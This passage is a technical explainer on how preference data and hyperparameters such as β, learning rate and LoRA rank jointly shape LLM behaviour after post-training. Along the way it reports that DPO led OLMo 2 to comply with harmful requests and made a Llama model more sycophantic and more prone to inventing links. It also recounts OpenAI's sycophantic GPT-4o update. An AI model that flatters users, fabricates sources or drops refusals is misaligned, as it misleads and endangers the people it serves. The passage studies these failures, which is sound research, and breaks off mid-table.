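*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* varied the data more cleanly than most comparisons of datasets, because its runs with a given training method differed only in their labels. The researchers chose US survey questions that two groups usually answer differently. The pairs of groups were Democrats and Republicans, college graduates and people with at most a high school education, and evangelical Protestants and everyone else. An AI model reworded each training question in 25 ways. The labels favored the first group's most common answer in a share $p$ of the examples and the second group's in the rest. The researchers tried 11 values of $p$, from 0 to 100%, with the same prompts and number of examples each time.

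They trained three base models with 7–8 billion parameters in five ways: SFT alone, SFT followed by DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Only the last stage used the chosen mixture, and the earlier stages used an even one. Two scores describe the result:

$$\mathrm{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1+n_2}, \qquad \mathrm{Amp}(p) = \begin{cases}\mathrm{Agr}(p)-p & \text{if } p>0.5\\ p-\mathrm{Agr}(p) & \text{if } p<0.5\end{cases}$$

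Here $n_1$ is the number of test questions on which the model's most likely answer matches the first group's most common answer, and $n_2$ is the corresponding count for the second group. An agreement score of 0.5 means the model matches both groups equally often. Amplification is positive if the model leans further toward a group than its training data does. For example, a Llama model trained with SFT and then DPO on 60% Democratic answers had an agreement score of 0.75, so its amplification was 15 points.

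The mixture set the direction. Agreement with a group rose with that group's share of the labels, including on questions that weren't in the training data, although the shift there was smaller. On questions that training had covered in other words, amplification was positive in 44 of the 45 combinations of model, topic and method. Averaging the published scores for those questions over the nine combinations of model and topic gives:

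| Training sequence | Average amplification (points) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| **SFT** | 15.4 | 13.2 and 17.3 |
| **SFT, DPO** | 16.5 | 13.6 and 18.0 |
| **SFT, GRPO** | 8.9 | 1.1 and 15.2 |
| **SFT, DPO, GRPO** | 4.4 | 0.2 and 8.4 |
| **SFT, GRPO, DPO** | 12.9 | −5.7 and 17.6 |

The highest possible average is 25 points. The averages differed by up to 12 points between the five sequences, 3 between the models and 2 between the topics, so the sequence mattered more than the model or the topic, at least among those tested. Adding GRPO after DPO reduced amplification in all nine combinations, by 6.6 to 17.7 points. SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO differed by only about 1 point.

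The researchers repeated the party experiment with three seeds. The typical standard deviation of the agreement score at a single mixture ranged from 1.2 to 7.6 points, depending on the model and the sequence. The larger differences between sequences are probably real, but chance could easily explain the smaller ones.

The effect of the method also depends on the model. On the Llama and OLMo models, GRPO straight after SFT gave about 12 points of amplification, and adding DPO between them reduced this to about 4. On the Qwen model, adding DPO raised amplification from 2 points to 6. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (Sinha, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. After ORPO training on UltraFeedback, a Llama model's average score on a chat benchmark fell from 6.33 to 2.12, while a SmolLM model's score barely changed.

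### What the values experiment leaves open

The method isn't a hyperparameter, and the experiment never varied β or the learning rate within a method. The methods also differed in their settings, so comparing them measures the effect of each algorithm together with its settings. SFT used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-4}$, 40 times the rate for DPO and GRPO. DPO used a β of 0.1, while GRPO had no KL penalty.

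The exact solution predicts that β matters a great deal for DPO. If 60% of the labels favor one answer, the reward gap is the log-odds of 60%, or about 0.41. Starting from an even split, the ideal DPO model would give that answer 98% of the time at β = 0.1, 69% at β = 0.5 and 60% at β = 1, so at β = 1 it would reproduce the mixture in the labels without amplifying it.

Some of the amplification also comes from the scoring method. If a model learns a 60–40 split on every question and the test counts only its most likely answer, its agreement score is 1, even though its probabilities match the training data exactly. When the researchers used the full answer probabilities instead, amplification fell for all five sequences, most of all for SFT, but didn't disappear. They note that the ranking of the sequences may depend on the score used.

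It is also unclear how much the models learned about opinions. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, the effect of the mixture usually reversed too, so that more Democratic labels led to fewer Democratic answers. The models had apparently learned partly to choose high or low option numbers. The labels still caused the change in behavior, but calling it a change in "values" may overstate what the models learned.

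### Why balanced data didn't remove a leaning

In a second experiment, the researchers started from 11 Llama models whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0 to 0.99, and tried to bring each one to 0.5. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture achieved this whatever the starting point. DPO on balanced data left the models close to where they started. DPO needed 70% Democratic labels to bring the most Republican model to 0.5.

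The KL-regularized objective should produce this result. Balanced labels give a reward gap of zero, so the ideal model is the reference model, which here is the leaning model itself. SFT isn't tied to a reference model and learns the proportions in its data. Its much higher learning rate may also have helped.

The share of opposing labels that DPO needs to offset a model's existing preference should depend on β. Suppose the starting model favors Republican answers with log-odds of 8.5, a value chosen to match the 70% result. The ideal DPO model would then be evenly balanced with about 60% Democratic labels at β = 0.05, 70% at β = 0.1 and 99% at β = 0.5. A team that trained at a high β and saw little change might blame its new data, even though the KL penalty was preserving the old behavior.

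GRPO samples eight answers to each question and trains the model on the differences in their rewards, so a model that gives the same answer eight times learns nothing. With SFT, DPO and GRPO in that order, 4 of the 11 Llama models, 5 of the 11 Qwen models and 8 of the 11 OLMo models couldn't reach an even balance with any mixture. DPO makes models more confident, which leaves less variation for GRPO to use. This may also be why the same sequence amplified least in the first experiment. If GRPO changed those models less, longer training or more varied sampling could increase the amplification.

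### Response length

By 2023, several teams had noticed that RLHF made answers longer, and most had treated this as a side effect of PPO. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause by varying parts of the RLHF process. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: human comparisons of long answers (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by upvotes (Stack), and dialogues with AI-generated preferences (RLCD).

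"A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF" measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length. When answers of similar length were compared, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The paper then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Models trained with this formula beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. Models trained with the ordinary reward models beat it in 58%, 58% and 63%.

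The labels favored longer responses much less strongly than the reward models did. The longer response won 55.7% of the comparisons in WebGPT, 59.6% in Stack and 63.1% in RLCD. WebGPT had the smallest imbalance, but its reward model's scores correlated most strongly with length (0.72). Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models learned little from most pairs and were confident mainly about those where the longer response had won. How often longer responses win is therefore a poor predictor of how much a dataset will lengthen answers.

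Their remedies included a stronger KL penalty and several changes to the preference data. The table gives the average length in tokens, with the win rate against standard PPO in parentheses:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SFT model** | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| **Standard PPO** | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| **KL coefficient tripled, from 0.04 to 0.12** | 120 (45%) | 250 (45%) | 97 (43%) |
| **Pairs balanced by length** | no result | 148 (57%) | 82 (44%) |
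| **Extra pairs with off-topic rejected responses** | 139 (49%) | 256 (58%) | 112 (44%) |

The stronger penalty (a larger β) removed most of the increase in length on WebGPT but had almost no effect on the other two datasets. Balancing the pairs had its largest effect on Stack, where answers became shorter than the SFT model's and the judges preferred them to standard PPO's. This fits the theory that a larger β can shrink a shift but only a change in the reward can reverse it. The judges may favor long answers, which would make their preference for the shorter Stack answers more convincing and the losses under the stronger penalty harder to interpret.

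Balancing worked less well on other datasets. On RLCD, the reward model's correlation with length fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, so the data probably contained other cues correlated with length. On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model picked the better response only 52.6% of the time, barely above chance. Balancing also discards pairs, so these runs changed the dataset's size as well as its composition.

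The runs that rewarded length alone give the clearest evidence on the KL penalty, because the reward was the same with and without it. Removing the penalty lengthened answers from 118 to 167 tokens on WebGPT and from 98 to 163 on RLCD. On Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit, length hardly changed. Removing the penalty also lowered the win rate over the SFT model, from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to add length in more useful ways.

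Together, these experiments trace the push toward longer answers to the reward and show that the KL coefficient can determine how much longer the answers get. But Singhal and colleagues didn't combine balanced pairs with a stronger KL penalty, so the size of the interaction between the two is unknown. DPO may also behave differently because it has no separate reward model. The DPO runs by Rafailov and colleagues described earlier suggest that the share of the change explained by length depends on how far training has gone.

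### Loss of diversity: two explanations

Preference-tuned models often give nearly the same answer each time to a request that has many good answers. For example, a model asked five times for a joke about coffee may tell the same joke each time. Researchers call this mode collapse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can leave a model less varied or more varied than its target, depending on the model and dataset. A study therefore has to compare the preference-tuned model with the SFT model, not only with the base model, to measure what preference tuning contributed.

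Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace the loss of diversity to the labels. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process, so labelers may prefer typical text even when it is no better. Zhang and colleagues model this by adding a term to the reward:

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y) + \alpha\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{true}}$ is the response's actual quality, and α is how strongly labelers prefer text that is likely under the reference model. They also include a noise term, which depends only on the prompt and doesn't affect the result. To estimate α, they took 6,874 pairs of responses from the HelpSteer dataset with matching correctness ratings and checked whether people rated the likelier response as more helpful. People did, and the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, using two different base models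 to calculate the likelihoods.

Putting this reward into the exact solution gives:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{\,r_{\mathrm{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

If α is positive, the exponent is greater than 1, so responses that were already likely gain probability at the expense of the others. When many answers are equally good, as with jokes or stories, the model favors the more typical ones. This happens even with a perfect reward model and a perfect optimizer, because the bias is in the preferences.

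GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, blame the objective and its usual settings. They start from the same exact solution and calculate how likely it makes one response relative to another:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

At a low β, a small difference in reward can produce a very large difference in probability. If the reference model gives two responses the same probability and their rewards differ by 0.01, then at β = 0.001 the one with the higher reward becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If the rewards are equal, as they are when a rule gives every correct solution the same score, β has no effect on the responses' relative probabilities. A correct solution that was 100 times less likely than another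 in the reference model remains 100 times less likely. A model that reaches the optimum can therefore lack diversity even if nothing went wrong in training.

### One formula for both

The two explanations describe the same ratio. Replacing the reward in the last formula with Zhang and colleagues' version gives:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\beta}\right)\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_2)} + \frac{r_{\mathrm{true}}(y_1)-r_{\mathrm{true}}(y_2)}{\beta}$$

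If α is zero, labelers have no preference for typical text. When answers are equally good, the last term is zero, which leaves Zhang and colleagues' tiebreaker.

Take two equally good jokes, the first of which is twice as likely as the second under the reference model. After tuning, the ratio between them would be:

| | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **No bias (α = 0)** | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| **Biased labels (α = 0.57)** | 3 to 1 | 104 to 1 |

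Biased labels and a lower β together almost eliminate the second joke. Lowering β has no effect if the labels are unbiased, and biased labels have little effect if β is 1. For equally good answers, the collapse therefore can't be attributed to the data or β alone, because the bias affects the result only through the ratio α/β.

If the answers differ in quality, a low β is enough on its own to make the model strongly favor the better one. Suppose the labels are unbiased and the first joke's reward is higher by 0.1. The model then favors that joke by 2.2 to 1 at β = 1, 5.4 to 1 at β = 0.1 and about 44,000 to 1 at β = 0.01. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the difference in reward is meaningful or an error in the reward model.

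The formula also explains the remedy that GX-Chen and colleagues propose. They raise the reward of good responses that have low probability under the reference model, just enough to make all good responses equally probable in the ideal model. In the formula, this adds a reward for untypical text with α = −β, which makes the exponent zero. They report that this improved both quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures.

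*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a third explanation. It attributes the collapse to maximizing average reward and treats the KL penalty as only counteracting the collapse. This is compatible with the formula when rewards differ, because a smaller β gives the reward more influence. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by that outcome's probability, so that rare good outcomes count for more.

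### How strong is the evidence on diversity?

The formula shows that a preference for typical text can reduce diversity, but not how much of the loss it explains. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole response. For two 100-token responses, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 for the whole response. At β = 0.1, the exponent is then about 1.06 instead of 6.7, and the ratio between the two jokes would rise only from 2 to about 2.1. At β = 0.01, the ratio would rise to 3. The bias could still matter for long responses whose likelihoods differ greatly, but the table above probably overstates its usual effect.

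The estimate may also partly reflect real differences in quality, because two responses with the same correctness rating can still differ in clarity, and clear writing is often more predictable. Zhang and colleagues also calculated likelihoods with base models, whereas preference tuning usually starts from an SFT model. If the two models differ in which answers are typical, the bias favors the base model's typical answers, and the tuned distribution is no longer simply the reference distribution raised to a power.

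Zhang and colleagues' remedy is a prompt that asks the model for several answers along with their probabilities. In creative writing, it made the answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from an ordinary request. This suggests that tuned models retain much of their earlier variety, but it doesn't identify the cause, since the prompt might work equally well if a low β were responsible. Asking for probabilities may not be essential, as *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking for all the answers worked about as well. On simple questions, 20 answers from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered about 67% of the possibilities with either prompt. GPT-4o covered 67% when asked for all the answers and 62% when also asked for probabilities.

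The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the objective because it changes the rewards used in training. But it would also counteract labeler bias, so its success doesn't show that the labels were unbiased.

### A warning from supervised fine-tuning

An effect that seems to come from the data can depend on a training setting that nobody thought to vary. In subliminal learning, a "teacher" model with a trait, such as a love of cats, writes sequences of random-looking numbers. A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes develops the same trait. The early experiments on open models used LoRA with a rank of 8, where the rank limits how many independent directions the added weights can use. The effect appeared for only a few animals, including cats and penguins.

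Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment at many ranks, using SFT and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. For wolves, the share of responses that named the teacher's animal was 8.9% before training. After training, it was:

| LoRA rank | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Responses naming a wolf** | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 46.3% | 37.1% | 10.3% |

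Training all the weights instead of using LoRA also eliminated the effect. With LoRA, the effect was strongest at rank 8 for cats and at rank 64 for eagles, and it did not appear at any rank for dolphins. A researcher who used only rank 8 could therefore conclude that the cat data carried a trait and the eagle data barely did, when the difference was partly due to the rank.

The measured effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. The rank-32 model named a wolf in 50.4% of responses when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in 12.9% without it. Drawing a new random sample of numbers from the same teacher also changed the result more than changing the training seed did.

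The teacher's numbers must carry the information about which animal to prefer, because the LoRA rank can't supply it. But whether the student learns that preference depends on the rank. Calling the effect a LoRA artifact therefore overstates the role of the setting, just as the earlier account overstated the role of the data. This is another interaction between the two, and changing only the data or only the rank would not have revealed it.

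The rank is also hard to vary by itself. LoRA multiplies its added weights by a constant divided by the rank, so raising the rank reduces the multiplier unless the constant rises too. A sweep over ranks can therefore change the scale of the updates as well as the number of directions they span.

Some effects of data are less fragile. The survey-opinion study repeated its party experiment on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with LoRA and with full fine-tuning. The models amplified the mixture both times, and on average slightly more with full fine-tuning, even though its learning rate was ten times lower.

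## Can the cause be found after training is over?

The cause can be only partly identified after training. A team that has kept its preference data can look for the pairs that pushed the model toward a behavior, remove or relabel them, and train again. If the behavior fades, those pairs helped cause it at the settings the team used. The test can't show whether a different β, learning rate or number of epochs would have reduced the behavior as well, and no study described below repeated a removal with only those settings changed.

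### Scoring each pair

Researchers call the search for a behavior's cause in the training data "training data attribution." It scores each training example for its part in the behavior. The score can come from gradients, the model's internal activations, or a judge model that reads the example.

A gradient score estimates how the loss on an example of the behavior, $z'$, would change if a training pair $z$ counted slightly more. The standard formula is the influence function:

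$$I(z,z') = -\,\nabla L(z')^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

Here $\nabla L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's weights, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. A negative value means more weight on $z$ would make the behavior more likely. Nobody can invert $H$ exactly for a model with billions of weights, so practical methods approximate the inverse or leave it out. A method called LESS leaves it out and measures how well the two gradients align.

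For DPO, these scores depend on β. A pair's gradient contains the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, which shrinks as the pair's margin Δ grows. Suppose pair A points toward the behavior twice as strongly as pair B, but the model has already learned A, so A has a margin of 30 and B has a margin of zero. A's score is about a fifth of B's at β = 0.1 and 1.7 times B's at β = 0.01, so changing β reverses their ranking even though the data is the same.

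*More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) used gradient scores to explain how training on HH-RLHF changed four models with 1.4 to 7 billion parameters. On average, agreement with stereotypes rose by 150% and accuracy on a truthfulness test fell by 25%, while the models got better at recognizing immoral actions. Most of the change in stereotypes and truthfulness came from SFT on the chosen responses, before PPO or DPO began. For each stage, the study scored the training examples against the model's responses from before and after that stage. PPO doesn't train on the preference pairs directly, so for that stage the study scored each pair's influence on the reward model.

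Li and colleagues didn't remove the high-scoring examples and retrain, so the scores are still predictions. They describe the scores as "post-hoc in nature" and assume that influential examples stay influential as the model changes. The averages are also hard to check against the benchmarks. A high average means that many examples contributed to a change, but a low one can mean that a few examples drove most of it.

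Each model had only one configuration, which differed between models. The DPO learning rate was $10^{-6}$ for the smallest model and $2\times10^{-8}$ for the two largest. Smaller models generally had larger scores, which Li and colleagues attribute mainly to their having fewer weights. The fiftyfold difference in learning rate could also have contributed.

### Tracing a loss of refusals in OLMo 2

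Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) goes further, because it tests its scores by retraining. Goodfire is a company that studies the inner workings of models. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model refused certain harmful requests after SFT, but after DPO it often complied if the prompt also included an instruction about format. The researchers looked for the responsible pairs as follows:

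1. They generated 8,000 harmful prompts and kept the 150 on which the SFT model refused and the DPO model complied only when the extra instruction was present.
2. They ran both models' responses through the SFT model and averaged its activations over each response. Subtracting the SFT response's average from the DPO response's, and averaging over the 150 prompts, gave one vector for the behavior.
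3. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, they subtracted the rejected response's average activations from the chosen response's in the same way.
4. They ranked the pairs by how closely their vectors pointed in the same direction as the behavior's.
5. They removed the top pairs or switched their labels, repeated DPO from the SFT model, and tested the result on 120 other prompts.

In the highest-ranked pairs, the chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. The reverse was true in the lowest-ranked pairs, so the dataset included preferences for both compliance and refusal. GPT-4o had graded the responses against a rubric, and the highest-graded response became the chosen one.

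| Change to the data | Fall in harmful responses |
|---|---|
| **Remove the top 30,000 pairs** | 63% |
| **Switch the labels of the top 30,000 pairs** | 78% |
| **Remove all pairs with a response from any of four source models** | 84% |

Xiao and Aranguri compared their ranking with random removal, with LESS, and with a judge model that graded how toxic each response was. When they removed 30,000 pairs, their ranking reduced the behavior more than the other methods did, but LESS and the judge did better for the smallest removal. Their ranking also cost the least, at about $30 of computing time once the behavior vector existed, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

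Switching labels is the cleanest of the three tests because it leaves the prompts, the responses and the number of updates unchanged. Any difference must then come from the labels or from chance. Removing 30,000 pairs also shortens training by about 8% if the epochs and batch size stay the same. Removing 30,000 random pairs is a good control because it shortens training by the same amount.

The 84% figure is harder to interpret. The data came from 20 source models, and if all 20 were equally common, dropping four would remove about 37% of the pairs and shorten training by the same proportion. Some of the improvement could come from the shorter training. Those four models were also the most effective of several sets picked by different rankings.

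### What a successful removal shows

A removal compares two runs at one configuration. In this invented example, the reference model shows a behavior 5% of the time, and the full dataset gives it a reward gap of 0.3. Removing the top pairs cuts the gap to 0.1. The formula for a constant extra reward then gives these rates:

| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| **All pairs** | 51% | 13% |
| **Top pairs removed** | 13% | 7% |

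At β = 0.1, removing the pairs cuts the behavior by 76%, and so does keeping them and tripling β to 0.3. These effects overlap, as in the four-run example, so they aren't shares of a total. The effect of removing the pairs also depends on β. At β = 0.3, removing the same pairs cuts the behavior by only 45%.

So Xiao and Aranguri's 63% means that the 30,000 pairs made a large difference in that recipe, not that the data caused 63% of the behavior and the hyperparameters caused the rest. Their scores couldn't have shown the role of β either, because each pair's vector comes from the SFT model and would be the same at any β.

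### Predicting the changes before training

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, tried to predict what DPO would teach a model before running it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's activations into many features, most of which respond to a recognizable concept. They ran the 260,000 OLMo 3 preference pairs through an SFT version of Llama 3.1 8B and measured which groups of features were more active in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They expected the corresponding concepts to become more common after DPO.

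The predictions matched the observed changes with an $R^2$ of 0.9. A second version predicted changes for particular kinds of prompts and had an $R^2$ of 0.58. This task is harder because a typical group of prompts made up only about 0.1% of the data. The comparison used prompts from the preference dataset, so the fit might be worse on unfamiliar ones.

Several of the predicted changes were unwelcome. The data rewarded compliance with some unsafe requests, and DPO made the model less robust on safety benchmarks. DPO also made the model more flattering about nonsensical physics theories and more likely to invent links when asked about sensitive topics. The score on a general sycophancy test hardly changed, because the SFT model's score was already high.

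This is strong evidence that the preference data determine which behaviors grow and which shrink, but it provides very little information about β. In the exact solution, changing β multiplies all the shifts in log-odds by the same factor, and multiplying every observed change by the same factor does not change a squared correlation. A prediction could therefore have an $R^2$ of 0.9 at two values of β even if the changes were twice as large at one of them.

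Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a summary of this work for a wider audience, says that data limits what a model can achieve and that hyperparameters only determine how close it gets to that limit. This may be a useful rule of thumb for capabilities, but these experiments don't test it. It also fits unwanted behaviors poorly, because a team wants to know how strongly the model will show them at the settings it plans to use.

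Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent the unwanted changes by filtering the data, adjusting the reward, or altering the prompts or activations during training. For four behaviors tied to particular prompts, their best method reduced each one on average, but only the drop in invented links was statistically significant. In one case, DPO still made the model more willing to write an odd genre of fan fiction after they removed the pairs that rewarded it. They found a much larger group of examples of the genre in the SFT data, which a search limited to the preference pairs would have missed.

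### When removal doesn't work

A failed removal is harder to interpret than a successful one. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee (2026) studied supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not preference tuning. They started from a 7-billion-parameter model that hadn't yet had SFT and trained LoRA weights on 25,000 examples from the OLMo 3 SFT data. They picked seven behaviors that appeared after training, including bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behavior, they removed the 10% or 25% of examples with the highest scores and retrained.

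Except for refusal, removing the top-scoring examples generally reduced a behavior no more than removing random ones, whether the scores came from gradients, activations or a judge model. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained both "valid" and a word such as "feeling" or "concern", yet removing the top 10% didn't make the model validate feelings less. Stripping the bold markers from the training data didn't reduce bold text either. One removal seemed to reduce references to ethical theories, but the resulting model had barely become an assistant and scored like the untrained model on every behavior.

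The scoring methods themselves weren't useless. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) points out that real training data have no known right answer for attribution, which is why researchers usually test these methods on data they have planted. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, a combination that makes a model give harmful answers on unrelated topics. They then removed the 6,000 examples that each method ranked highest:

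| Removal method | Share of the risky examples removed | Harmful answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| **No removal** | 0% | 18.7% |
| **Random** | 50% | 13.9% |
| **Gradients** | 71% | 12.2% |
| **Activations** | 68% | 6.1% |
| **Probe (a classifier trained on activations)** | 76% | 2.7% |
| **Judge model** | 97% | 0.0% |

The gradient method removed slightly more of the risky examples than the activation method but reduced the behavior much less. Finding the right examples and changing the behavior are therefore different tests, and a study that reports only the first may overstate how useful its scores are.

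Rosser and Lee suspect that the starting model had already learned most of the seven behaviors as parts of an assistant persona, and that almost any assistant-like data brings the persona out. Training on coding problems alone also produced most of the behaviors, though it didn't increase refusal. Adding back the examples that scored highest for refusal restored that behavior.

Readers objected that the model's earlier training had included data much like the SFT examples, so removing them from the last stage left similar examples in place. One reader ran a quick replication, warning that it could be off in subtle ways. It suggested that removing bold from the right examples does help, and found that the starting model already used bold in 69% of answers, not 29%. Readers also objected that the trained model was a weak assistant, giving usable answers 49% of the time, compared with 98% for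 the released OLMo 3 model.

The results may not carry over to DPO. SFT trains a model to imitate everything in a response, whereas DPO trains it on the difference between two responses. If both use bold text equally, the pair does little to make the model use more of it. Each behavior may therefore come from fewer pairs, which would make it easier to remove. The two removal studies also agree about refusal, which is the behavior Xiao and Aranguri traced and the one Rosser and Lee filtered out.

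If removing examples barely changes the behavior, that doesn't show that the hyperparameters caused it. The remaining examples may teach the same thing. The behavior may also be so common that weakening the data's influence barely reduces it. In the four-run example, reducing the new data's reward gap by a tenth lowers agreement with false claims by 4.6 points at β = 0.1 but by only 0.8 at β = 0.05. A team that ran the test at the lower β could wrongly conclude that the removed pairs had no effect.

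### Has anyone repeated a removal with other settings?

Xiao and Aranguri don't report repeating the data removal with another β, learning rate or number of epochs. They found the same loss of refusals in the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, but they didn't filter that model's data. Bhalla and colleagues deliberately kept the DPO settings the same with and without their interventions, which is the right way to measure the interventions but doesn't show what effect the settings have.

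To test their methods, they planted traits such as excessive formality in about 5% of the preference pairs, and trained with a β of 2 and a learning rate of $10^{-7}$. The planted pairs weren't enough on their own, so they planted the trait in the SFT data as well. They note that they could instead have used a lower β and a higher learning rate, but that this would have damaged the model's general abilities. Whether the planted pairs produced the trait therefore depended on the hyperparameters and on the reference model. They give no rates for this, so we can't tell how large the interaction was or whether β or the learning rate mattered more.

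Rosser and Lee came closest to a rerun. They repeated two data removals, starting from an earlier checkpoint of OLMo 3 that had not yet seen assistant-like data, and trained for four times as long. Filtering worked somewhat better, especially for validating feelings. Either the different starting model or the longer training could be the reason, though an effect of the starting model would fit their explanation.

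Tools for inspecting a finished model have a similar problem. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) planted a behavior using three training procedures, two of them based on DPO, and measured how easily interpretability methods could detect it. Generating the training data differently made the behavior harder to detect in all three models and changed the ranking of the procedures. An inspection may therefore miss a behavior because of the particular combination of data and training.

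A team can roughly estimate the effect of β without retraining, using Liu and colleagues' decoding method, which imitates other values of β. By applying it to both the original model and the one trained without the suspect pairs, the team would be able to fill in a table like the one above from two training runs. The method assumes that training came close to the exact solution, and it can't be used to estimate the effects of the learning rate or the number of epochs.

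### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why testing each training change separately may not be enough. OpenAI says it often tests many small adjustments independently, then combines them into one model and evaluates that model before launch. In this case, the combined model did well in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked sycophancy.

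That gap leaves at least two possible explanations. The changes may have interacted, so that each was harmless alone but not in combination, or each may have added a little sycophancy that nobody measured. Five changes that each add 2 points would add 10 together without any interaction. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but those tests didn't measure sycophancy, so they rule out neither explanation.

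Withdrawing the whole update let OpenAI compare the old model with the new one. The difference is evidence that something in the update was responsible, but it can't show which change, because all of them were removed at once. OpenAI had also reduced much of the problem a day earlier by editing the system prompt, which shows that a team can suppress a behavior without knowing what caused it.

OpenAI's explanation, that a new reward based on user ratings diluted the main reward, involves both data (the ratings) and a hyperparameter (their weight). Suppose the main reward scores flattering answers 0.2 lower than other answers, and the user ratings score them 0.3 higher. If the ratings have 30% of the total weight, the combined reward scores flattering answers 0.05 lower, and training reduces flattery. At 50%, it scores them 0.05 higher, and training increases flattery. The ratings are the same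 in both cases, so the increase depends on their weight as well as their content. A stronger KL penalty would have limited the damage without removing its source.

### The goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a more thorough investigation of a less serious problem. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%, and later models mentioned goblins and other creatures more often still. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used to train an optional "Nerdy" personality. Four comparisons support this account:

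| Comparison | What it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **The Nerdy personality gave 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions** | A general trend in language, which would spread more evenly | Whether the personality's prompt or its training was responsible |
| **In 76.2% of datasets, the Nerdy reward was higher for answers with creature words than for other answers to the same task** | A reward that was neutral about such answers | Whether it favored the words or the playful style around them |
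| **During training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt** | An effect of the prompt alone | Whether another part of training raised both |
| **GPT-5.5 used the words more than GPT-5.4, though it never launched with the personality** | A habit that needs the personality in use | Which of the many differences between the two models mattered |

In the first comparison, Nerdy responses contained, on average, about 78 times as many goblin mentions as other responses. But the Nerdy prompt asked for playful language, so much of that difference might have existed without any special reward.

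The second comparison gives the most direct evidence about the data because it checks the sign of the reward gap within each task. The third supports OpenAI's conclusion that the habit spread from the Nerdy training to ordinary responses. OpenAI also found many examples with creature words in GPT-5.5's SFT data, and suspects a feedback loop in which one model's rewarded answers become training examples for the next.

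None of this shows how much the training settings contributed. For a rare word, a 175% rise is an increase of about 1 in log-odds. If a single round of training with a KL penalty had produced the whole rise, the exact solution would fit a reward gap of 0.1 at β = 0.1 and a gap of 0.01 at β = 0.01 equally well. A slight preference in the reward could have been enough if the penalty was weak, and a longer run could have had a similar effect.

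OpenAI's remedy also combined two changes, removing the reward that favored goblins and filtering out training data that contained creature words. If later models rarely mention goblins, that will support OpenAI's account as a whole, but it won't show whether removing the reward would have been enough or whether the old examples would have sustained the habit. OpenAI describes no run with only one of these changes, and none that kept the reward and the data but used a stronger KL penalty, a lower learning rate or fewer updates.

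## How can a study be designed to separate data from hyperparameters?

The surest way is to train a model on every combination of the changes in question. Suppose the team in the four-run example had also doubled the learning rate and added a second epoch, so that its new version differs from the old one in four ways:

| Factor | Old version (−) | New version (+) |
|---|---|---|
| **D: preference data** | Old dataset | New dataset |
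| **K: KL coefficient β** | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| **R: learning rate** | $5\times10^{-7}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| **E: epochs** | 1 | 2 |

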